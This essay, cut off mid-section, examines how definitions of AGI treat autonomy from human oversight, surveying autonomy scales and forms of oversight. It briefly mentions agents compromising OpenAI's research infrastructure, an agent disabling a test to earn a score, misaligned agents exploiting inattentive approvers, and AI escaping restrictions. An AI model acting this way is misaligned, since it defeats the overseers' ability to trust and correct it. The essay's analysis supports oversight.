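# Autonomy from Human Oversight as a Goal in Definitions of AGI

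## Background on AGI, AI agents and human oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which people the AI is compared with, and how independently it has to work. Independence affects safety most directly, because a system that can work without people may also end up running without human oversight.

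The AI company OpenAI has described its goals in terms of both autonomy and human supervision. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about AI's part in the company's own research, OpenAI says it is aiming for an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" and hopes to have one by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described the same planned system as one that would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

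These statements are compatible. An engineer who needs no help still has a manager, and supervision can be reduced considerably without ending. But a laboratory that wants "highly autonomous" systems has reason to test for different things, and reward different behavior in training, than one that wants supervised systems. It is harder to establish whether the wording makes any such difference in practice.

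### Models, agents and the people around them

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from training. Engineers run data through a large network of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes them to improve the outputs. A language model on its own takes in text, produces more text and stops.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that takes a series of actions toward a goal. The model reads the goal and picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Ordinary software, called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then picks the next action, and the loop continues until the task is finished or someone halts it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because results from the model alone are a poor guide to how the system will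 perform in use. They concede the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, so better tools can make the same model seem more intelligent. How independently a model works is also partly a choice about the harness, since the same model can wait for each question in a chat window or work unattended through the night.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, and agents also start other agents. The agents mostly write code, give technical help and monitor experiments. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what they write.

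Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train such agents. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, as long as the outcome can be scored. But if the score covers only the finished result, the agent gets no direct reward for stopping to ask a person whether it is on the right track.

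A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with one another and with people. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private, because a system whose training data included the answers can score well without any general ability. They want outsiders to audit both the tasks and the results. They also want a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, so that researchers can state what share of people a system beats. They warn that even then a benchmark shows only what a system can do, not what it will tend to do, and cannot replace a trial in the actual job. The designer of a test must also decide whether a person may help the system partway through, because a score earned with help available measures something different from a score earned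 without it, even on identical tasks.

Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Some oversight happens during a task, when a person intervenes to correct, redirect, approve or stop an agent's work. OpenAI counted such interventions by its own researchers over the preceding six months. Agents completed some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but more than half of these successes involved at least one intervention. The figure is rough because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out the cases it could not settle.

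People also oversee AI systems through higher-level decisions. At OpenAI, they still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

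In August, people placed further restrictions on a model called Astra after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by another 59.2 percent within a week, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models.

### Where the term came from

The term AGI first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a warning about arms races. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would make armed rivals more likely to strike first. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace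 people in tasks like running a factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

Gubrud's definition does not require the systems to be free of human command. They are meant to be used, and in Gubrud's scenario someone still gives the order. The danger is that no people are left between the order and its execution. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and Gubrud thought that these limits had slowed weapons development during the Cold War. An automated war machine could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance". A government could therefore keep full control at the top but lose the unplanned check that these human limits had provided.

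The term had a second origin, in work more favorable to the technology. According to Burnell and colleagues, the AI researcher Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel for a book. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) then used it to name a field distinct from "narrow AI", such as programs that play chess or diagnose diseases. Their definition, offered "loosely speaking", covers systems that solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were created. It also requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

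In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". They criticize earlier projects for lacking these qualities. In their view, SOAR, a long-running attempt at a unified model of cognition, had no real autonomy or self-understanding and remained a problem-solving tool.

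This claim is mostly about how a mind is organized and can't easily be read as a call to remove supervisors. Pennachin and Goertzel list the abilities an AGI should have: general problem-solving, efficiency in particular domains, the combined use of general and specialized skills, improvement with experience, and learning from the environment and from teachers. They don't list independence from people. They do ask for "autonomous and incremental learning", but the system may still learn from human trainers. OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses "autonomous" alongside "economically valuable work", where a reader is much more likely to take it to mean working without people.

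### Four uses of a definition

People use definitions of AGI to set research targets, trigger contracts or rules, anchor forecasts, and mark dangers. Wording that suits one of these purposes can be useless or even harmful for another.

When a definition of AGI serves as a research target, engineers use it to decide what to build. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a definition that would give "maximally useful guidance to practical AI work". OpenAI committed itself in its Charter to trying to build AGI directly, so its definition describes something the company intends to make. It is uncertain how far that wording still guides anyone. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the history of the phrase and found the Charter unchanged since at least March 2019. But in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive,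 Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and left out the definition.

For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, but "highly autonomous" is hard to apply in a contract. Willison cites press reports that a 2023 agreement between the companies tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. That test doesn't measure autonomy, since a system could pass it with people supervising every step or fail it while working entirely alone. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that revenue-sharing payments and some research rights would depend on the verdict. This arrangement lasted until April 2026, when Microsoft announced amended terms under which payments run through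 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

Legislators have also used the term, though less precisely than the lawyers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense act, orders the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials and write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also assess people's ability to override AI. The section defines AI by reference to an earlier act but does not define AGI. The committee must therefore choose a definition or work without one, and that choice could determine which systems its policy covers. Its report is due on January 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by the end of June 2026 showing whether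 the Pentagon had met the April deadline for forming the committee.

Some legal definitions of AI in general also mention independence. Under a draft federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, one way for a system to qualify as AI is to perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, instead describes an AI model as a component that "varies in its level of autonomy", which can include a model with very little autonomy. Aspen Digital sorts legal definitions of AI into four families and identifies autonomy as an emphasis of the one that began with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

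Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. Goertzel and Pennachin reported serious estimates ranging from five or ten years to centuries, and some of that spread could easily have come from people imagining different machines. Definitions still vary. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions based on human brains, economically valuable work, $100 billion in profits, and world economic growth of 10 percent a year. METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

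Requiring agents to work independently can change the forecast date for AGI even when the tasks stay the same. For example, the OpenAI tasks that agents completed with at least one intervention count as successes if the forecast is about work done with a person available, but not if it is about work done alone. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about those agents and still give different years.

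Writers have used the term AGI to warn of danger since Gubrud. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. METR lists loss of control among the severe risks of AGI and describes it as AI operating "beyond human oversight", whether because people gradually stop watching or because the system actively undermines them. Politicians have raised similar fears about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any person at intellectual work. The Washington Examiner, in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Senator Sanders and Representative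 Casar want to outlaw its development because they say such systems could operate beyond human control.

Independence from people thus appears both in a leading laboratory's description of what it wants to build and in descriptions of what could go wrong. The two kinds of independence overlap only partly. An agent that works alone for a week, keeps a readable record and stops when told to is highly autonomous but still well within human oversight. The term "highly autonomous" could also describe an agent that nobody can stop, which raises three questions. Do definitions of AGI make independence a goal, or do they only describe a capability? If they make it a goal, does that affect what companies test, train and deploy, or would commercial demand for agents that need less attention have produced the same systems anyway? What definition or measure could replace it and credit a system for what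 it can do, but not for doing it unsupervised?

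## What autonomy means, and how it is graded

People call a system autonomous for at least four reasons. It may be able to finish a task without help, be left to run without supervision, choose its own goals, or be impossible for anyone to redirect or stop in time. "Highly autonomous systems", the phrase in OpenAI's Charter, could refer to any of these. In familiar cases, a system can easily have one of these properties without another, and a good reason for wanting one can be a poor reason for wanting another.

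| | Finishes its task without help | Runs without supervision | Chooses its own goals | Beyond correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for one narrow task | Yes | No | No |
| Trusted night-shift worker | Yes, for most of the job | Yes, until morning | Yes, though the employer sets the work | No |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes, for parts of a flight | No | No | No, if the pilots can disengage it |
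| Coding agent | Often, depending on the task | Depends on the setup | Mostly subgoals | No, if people can halt it and it does not resist |

A household picks the temperature, and a thermostat then holds the room there all winter with nobody watching. An autopilot can also hold course and altitude for hours without help, but airlines still pay pilots to watch it, largely because its mistakes could kill everyone on board.

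When most people think of autonomy as a virtue, they probably picture the night-shift worker. Nobody checks the work until morning, and the worker has personal goals the employer did not choose, such as saving for a house. But if a manager calls at 2 a.m. with new instructions, the worker is expected to follow them.

With a coding agent, most of the answers depend on people's choices. The same agent can ask before every command or work through a list of bugs overnight. A person normally supplies the goal, and the agent picks subgoals, such as writing a test before changing a function. Someone can usually halt the agent, but that may be too late to prevent a particular action, such as deleting a database.

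A machine can be beyond correction without being intelligent. A buried land mine, for example, has no goals and almost no abilities, yet nobody can call it off. In AI, the worry is usually about corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown rather than resist them. A system without this disposition could be beyond correction even if it had an off-switch.

Choosing one's own goals is closest to what philosophers mean by autonomy. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls this strong autonomy and contrasts it with weak autonomy, the ability to choose the means to goals that come from outside. Engineers mostly work with the weak kind. The strong kind goes back to Kant, who held that a moral agent must determine the principles of its own actions. Yamada places the two on a continuous spectrum, which fits coding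 agents well. An agent told to make a website faster has to decide how fast is fast enough and which features it can sacrifice, so it sets part of the goal itself.

### From one ladder to two dimensions

Engineers were grading autonomy decades before anyone built a language model. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. They produced a ten-level scale, which Shneiderman (2020) reproduces in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

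At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a complete set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always (level 7), only if asked (level 8), or only if it decides to (level 9). At level 10 the computer "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

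These levels measure different things. The lowest ones concern who comes up with the options, the middle ones concern who authorizes the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people find out afterward. At level 10 the computer also ignores people, which has more to do with whether they can correct it than with how capable it is. A computer that acts without approval but stops as soon as someone objects has no obvious place on the scale.

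In 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, which suggests he had doubts about how they were used. That year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed separately grading four stages of a task: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system could then be highly automated in analyzing scans but hardly automated in treatment.

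Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, denied that autonomy is a single quantity and divided it into self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have either without the other. They called it over-trust when people let a machine operate freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities, and under-reliance when people hold back a machine that could have coped. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because failure would have been so expensive.

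NASA may have been right to use a team of engineers, even if the risk was small, since a rover failure could end the whole mission. Calling this caution "under-reliance" makes it look like an error, when it may simply reflect the stakes. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that people commonly restrict a machine's freedom when mistakes could be disastrous.

They also identified a problem that remains even when self-sufficiency and self-directedness are both high and well matched. People working with such a machine may not understand what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. The problem is worse if the machine can't respond to human direction once something goes wrong. Making the machine more competent does not solve this problem and can make it harder to notice.

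Unlike a single scale of autonomy, Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction separates what a machine can do from what people let it do. But "freedom from outside control" could still mean that nobody is watching the machine, that it sets its own goals, or that nobody can stop it. A laboratory might reasonably want the first without the other two.

Bradshaw and colleagues' objections to levels apply to today's agents with little change. A mission contains many functions that run at the same time, each with its own division of labor between person and machine, so no single level describes the whole. A coding agent, for example, might edit files freely, need permission to install software, and have no access to the servers that customers use. Their objections drew on a report by a U.S. Defense Science Board task force, which had recommended that the Pentagon abandon its debate over definitions of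 levels. The task force also concluded that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

Shneiderman objected that the ladder puts automation and human control at opposite ends of a single scale, so more of one means less of the other. He put them on separate axes and argued that designers should often, though not always, aim for high levels of both.

He illustrates the difference with four ways of giving pain relief to a hospital patient. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated pump sets doses from sensor data, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to set suitable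 doses, explains the limits to the patient, and lets a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps. It is more automated than the plain trigger design and also gives people more ways to control it.

His everyday examples are just as convincing. An elevator runs itself, but passengers choose the floor and see where the car is, and firefighters can override it. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the user can tap the screen to focus somewhere else. In both cases, people have control because they set the goal, can see the machine's state and can step in, even though they don't approve each action.

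These examples show that high automation and high control can coexist in devices with well-understood jobs, such as elevators and cameras, but not how to combine them in a system that does open-ended work. Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. In his chart, the self-driving cars of 2020 have high automation but inadequate human control, and cars with enough of both are a goal for 2040. He also acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and that researchers still lack objective measures of automation or control.

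Shneiderman accepts high automation with low human control for devices that must act very fast, such as airbags and pacemakers, provided that engineers design them with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor them in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is stricter. It applies his two axes to AI and treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem, citing trading algorithms that could destabilize a market before traders can react. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) stays closer to Shneiderman's view and lists both over-automation and over-control as failures.

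The Boeing 737 MAX is Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation. Its designers believed that an automated flight-control system called MCAS could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. The pilots were in charge of the aircraft, but they could hardly correct a system they did not know about.

### One agent at five levels

The newer scales concern AI agents and differ in what they grade. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts three of them by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the AI's role (as in Google DeepMind's levels) or the user's role.

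*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role of its user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and argues that developers can choose it separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

They also separate autonomy from agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs constantly in the background, doing sums that nobody checks. An agent that has a browser, a code editor and many other tools but regularly stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore make an agent safer by taking away tools or by adding points at which it must consult someone.

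To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five of their levels. The model, tools and request are the same at each level. The agent can operate a computer's interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the U.S. economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. When the user opens a browser, the agent suggests search queries. It summarizes reports on request and offers code completions when the user starts to analyze data. It takes no action without the user's approval.

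At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The user hands over the reading and summarizing but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references or repeating the same search, the user can take over its work at any time.

At level 3 the user becomes a consultant. The agent takes the lead and asks for advice, for instance on which areas of the literature to explore more deeply. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but can no longer edit its work or take over directly. A user who wants to see the research questions before quantitative analysis begins has to tell the agent, which then revises the plan.

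At level 4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user lists the actions that need permission. The agent displays its plan but does not invite comments on it. It chooses the datasets itself and consults the user only when it needs something, such as a password, a key for an analysis tool or confirmation of the report's format. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid using the tool.

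At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans the research, works around obstacles, analyzes the data and delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and shut it down with an emergency off-switch, but can't give it any other input.

Feng and colleagues offer this thought experiment as a set of sketches and don't compare the quality of the five reports. It does show that an agent's capability doesn't determine its level of autonomy. However, developers have somewhat more freedom to lower autonomy than to raise it. They can always make a capable agent ask more questions, but if they stop a weak agent from asking, it will fail without help.

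The user's request never changes, so even at level 5 the agent has not chosen its own goal. Someone can also still switch it off, so it is not fully beyond correction. The levels differ mostly in how much the user has to do, but they also reduce what the user can do, because the agent loses its takeover control at level 3 and accepts no input at level 5. An agent could need less from its user without restricting the user in this way. For example, it could work all night without asking anything and still accept a new instruction whenever its user sent one, much as the night-shift worker does. That agent doesn't quite fit any of the five descriptions, but many employers may want one like it.

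The scale is also an imperfect measure of human oversight, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. Two agents that constantly consult each other could both count as level 2 with no person involved, so a low level is evidence of human involvement only if the user is human.

Feng and colleagues do not treat higher levels as better. Approvers may stop paying attention and approve whatever they are shown, and a misaligned agent, one with goals contrary to its user's, could exploit this to gain more autonomy. At level 5, small errors can compound over many steps, and Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Possible exceptions are work so complex that a person's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, and closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

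### The case against full autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put more weight on what the agent can do. They adapt the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which Shneiderman had criticized as another misleading one-dimensional scale. They use "principal" to mean the person, group, or occasionally other AI system that directs the agent.

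| Level | What the system does | What is left to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, no autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Everything |
| A.1, restricted | Performs a single automated task | Direct oversight of all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Staying engaged and ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Input on critical decisions |
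| A.4, high | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversight when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

Autonomy is one of four dimensions in their framework. The others are efficacy (an agent's causal impact on its environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). Generating new goals belongs to the top level of goal complexity, so a system could in principle be fully autonomous on their scale and still pursue only goals that people gave it.

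The four profiled systems show that these dimensions are only loosely connected. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating (A.3) as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a far more general language model from 2024. Waymo's self-driving car has the highest autonomy rating of the four (A.4) but is less general than either of the two language models. A definition of AGI that includes both generality and autonomy therefore sets two separate requirements.

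The ratings also depend on what counts as part of the task. AlphaGo chooses every move without help, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it at A.3 because people start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. If the task were only to choose moves, AlphaGo would presumably rate higher.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that full autonomy "is not a desirable goal" because it means the principal loses control. They allow an exception if three conditions are all met: the system's impact is wholly contained, it is robustly aligned (its behavior reliably matches what people intend), and its capabilities are significantly limited. A game-playing program in a simulator might qualify, but a general system with internet access would not. An AGI would almost certainly be too capable to meet the third condition.

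This argument has a gap, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an A.5 system by its ability, as one that "is able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". The principal loses control only if people withdraw their oversight or the system evades it. A surgeon who could operate alone can still work in a hospital that reviews every operation. The argument is therefore strong against running a system at A.5, but much weaker against building one that could run that way. The ability itself still carries some risk, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping the restrictions meant to confine them, in which case the principal would no longer decide whether oversight continues.

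Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that developers can raise autonomy only by reducing "the frequency and strength of external direction or oversight". This also appears to contradict Shneiderman's view that high automation and high control can go together. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. An elevator that needs an operator less often has become more autonomous by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition. For Shneiderman, it has become more automated, and its passengers keep control because they can still choose a floor or call for help. It is reasonable to accept that people will step in less often as systems improve, but this does not mean they should lose the power to do so.

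### From "can" to "should"

If a coding agent has completed a hundred maintenance jobs in tests without any help, that is evidence that it can work unsupervised. Concluding that it should do the next job overnight with nobody watching requires several further premises.

One assumption is that the new job resembles the tests. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a home thermostat would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, and that software can perform very well within its limits but fail badly when circumstances change. A hundred successes on tidy test projects may be weak evidence of how a system will handle a company's twenty-year-old billing system.

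The agent must also tend to use the abilities it has. Burnell and colleagues warned that benchmarks of ability do not show how a system will tend to behave. An agent could be able to fix a bug and still disable the test that detects it, if that also earns a good score. More capability does not remove this problem and could make the shortcut harder to spot.

A system's mistakes must also be tolerable, whether because they are reversible, small or contained. Shneiderman describes flash crashes in which trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair such damage if they have adequate logs, but nobody can undo a car crash that way. People could therefore be justified in leaving a trading algorithm alone while closely watching an equally reliable self-driving car.

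The drawbacks of supervision must also outweigh its benefits. Sometimes they clearly do, as when an airbag must deploy before anyone could approve it, or when a reviewer who approves everything adds delay without adding safety. But a person may have reasons to stay involved that are unrelated to the agent's error rate, such as learning the work or keeping a skill that will matter when the automation fails.

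Finally, someone must have the authority to leave the agent alone and accept responsibility for the outcome. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that only people can bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. The comparison with a trusted night-shift worker is weakest here, because the worker can lose a job or a reputation, which is partly why the manager can go home. When an agent works the same shift, people remain responsible for what it does, even if they are asleep at the time.

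Engineers have overlooked these premises before. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board warned against introducing automation "because we can" without adequate thought for the human element. Aiming for full independence can also cause problems when a project falls short of it, because a team that expects no handover to people has little reason to design one well. The roboticist Robin Murphy, whom Shneiderman cites, proposed as a law that any robot deployment will fall short of its target level of autonomy and leave people without good enough ways to coordinate with the machine.

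Even if every premise holds, it follows only that people may stop watching, not that they should give up the ability to intervene. An off-switch carries some risk, since someone could press it by mistake or for bad reasons, but having one does not interrupt an agent that is working well. Doing without intervention is easiest to justify for a device like an airbag, which acts too fast for anyone to stop it. Even then, engineers can monitor airbags' performance across many cars and correct the design.

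## What human oversight requires of a capable system

Human oversight requires more than an off-switch. Suppose a coding agent mistakes a company's live customer database for a test copy and is about to delete it. To prevent this, someone has to see the command, realize which database it will delete, have permission to halt the agent, and do so before the command runs. The agent also has to stop when told. Oversight therefore depends on information, understanding, authority, time to act and a system that accepts correction, and the database could be lost if any one of these is missing.

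In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the overseer. In their view, the overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. An overseer lacks causal power if they have only "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that their workplace ignores by default. An overseer can also lack self-control through no fault of their own, since watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. They also argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, a company can't make someone responsible for an agent just by giving them the title of overseer.

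Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Several people can share oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a developer notices that the system's accuracy is drifting and retrains it, and a compliance officer can order retraining in response to patient reports.

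### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

People can approve each action before it happens, monitor the system with the power to step in, or review its work afterward. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate and monitoring to a switch. The two differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. If an agent tries to delete a database while its overseer is asleep, the deletion goes ahead under monitoring but not under approval. This difference is easy to miss on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where the change from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6 looks like any other step.

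Reviewing the agent's log the next morning may prevent a second deletion but not the first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives other examples of irreversible actions, including payments and emails to third parties, and argues that review alone is not enough when such actions carry unacceptable risk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks permission only after it has committed an irreversible action. Review can happen later if the agent holds the action until then. For instance, a person could check a day's outgoing emails in one sitting before any are sent.

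Having a person approve every action is rarely practical when an agent takes hundreds of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends requiring approval at selected points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and loosening the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that an agent waiting for approval of one action can continue with any work that doesn't depend on that action.

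Another option is to set limits before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while a periodic summary might reveal a breach of confidentiality only after it had happened. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must consult her, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers already configure agents and restrict what they can do before handing over a task.

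When a system acts too fast for anyone to step in, limits set in advance are often the only form of control. Baum and Laux point out that a driver can't interrupt emergency braking but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. However, people can't foresee every situation, and Baum and colleagues accept that rules can be badly specified, mistranslated into the system or not followed. They therefore keep a person available for the cases that the rules refer to a human, which will tend to be the unusual ones.

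### What automation does to the overseer

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer may see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the job, but Bainbridge observed that the operator is then left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. People must handle the hardest cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

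Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the automation fails. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and they lose track of its current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have time to do that.

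Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators would switch the process to manual.

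Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, a human can't monitor it, because the monitor has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. This claim seems too strong for work that is easier to check than to do, since a person who could not have written a program can still see that it crashes. It applies much better to an agent's research strategy, where a mistake might take months to show.

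Her remedies include simulator practice, a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing problem. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene. An agent that needs help once in a thousand jobs could therefore take much more work to oversee than one would expect from that rate.

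### Meaningful human control and responsibility

If constant attention is unrealistic, human control has to mean something else. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed an account of human control for autonomous weapons and extended it to systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might only push a button whenever a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

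Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so its behavior would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, which worked well until it was shown a husky in the snow. Baum and colleagues extend the point to a person's longer-term plans. A self-driving car may brake, merge and yield perfectly and still fail to respond to its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

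Tracing means that people can link an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands it and can properly bear moral responsibility for what it does. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who neglected to check a cockpit system before takeoff may be responsible for being unable to override it later.

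An agent that works all night unwatched could meet both conditions, so they allow a great deal of autonomy. They are also weaker than they may sound, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let a system track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its user's, and accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

Tracing concerns where responsibility should lie, but people may assign it differently. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Online participants from the UK and the US read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack. In a third, the AI also sets the goal, after deciding that money would increase its influence. About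 160 people each read one version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Causal role: AI | Causal role: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

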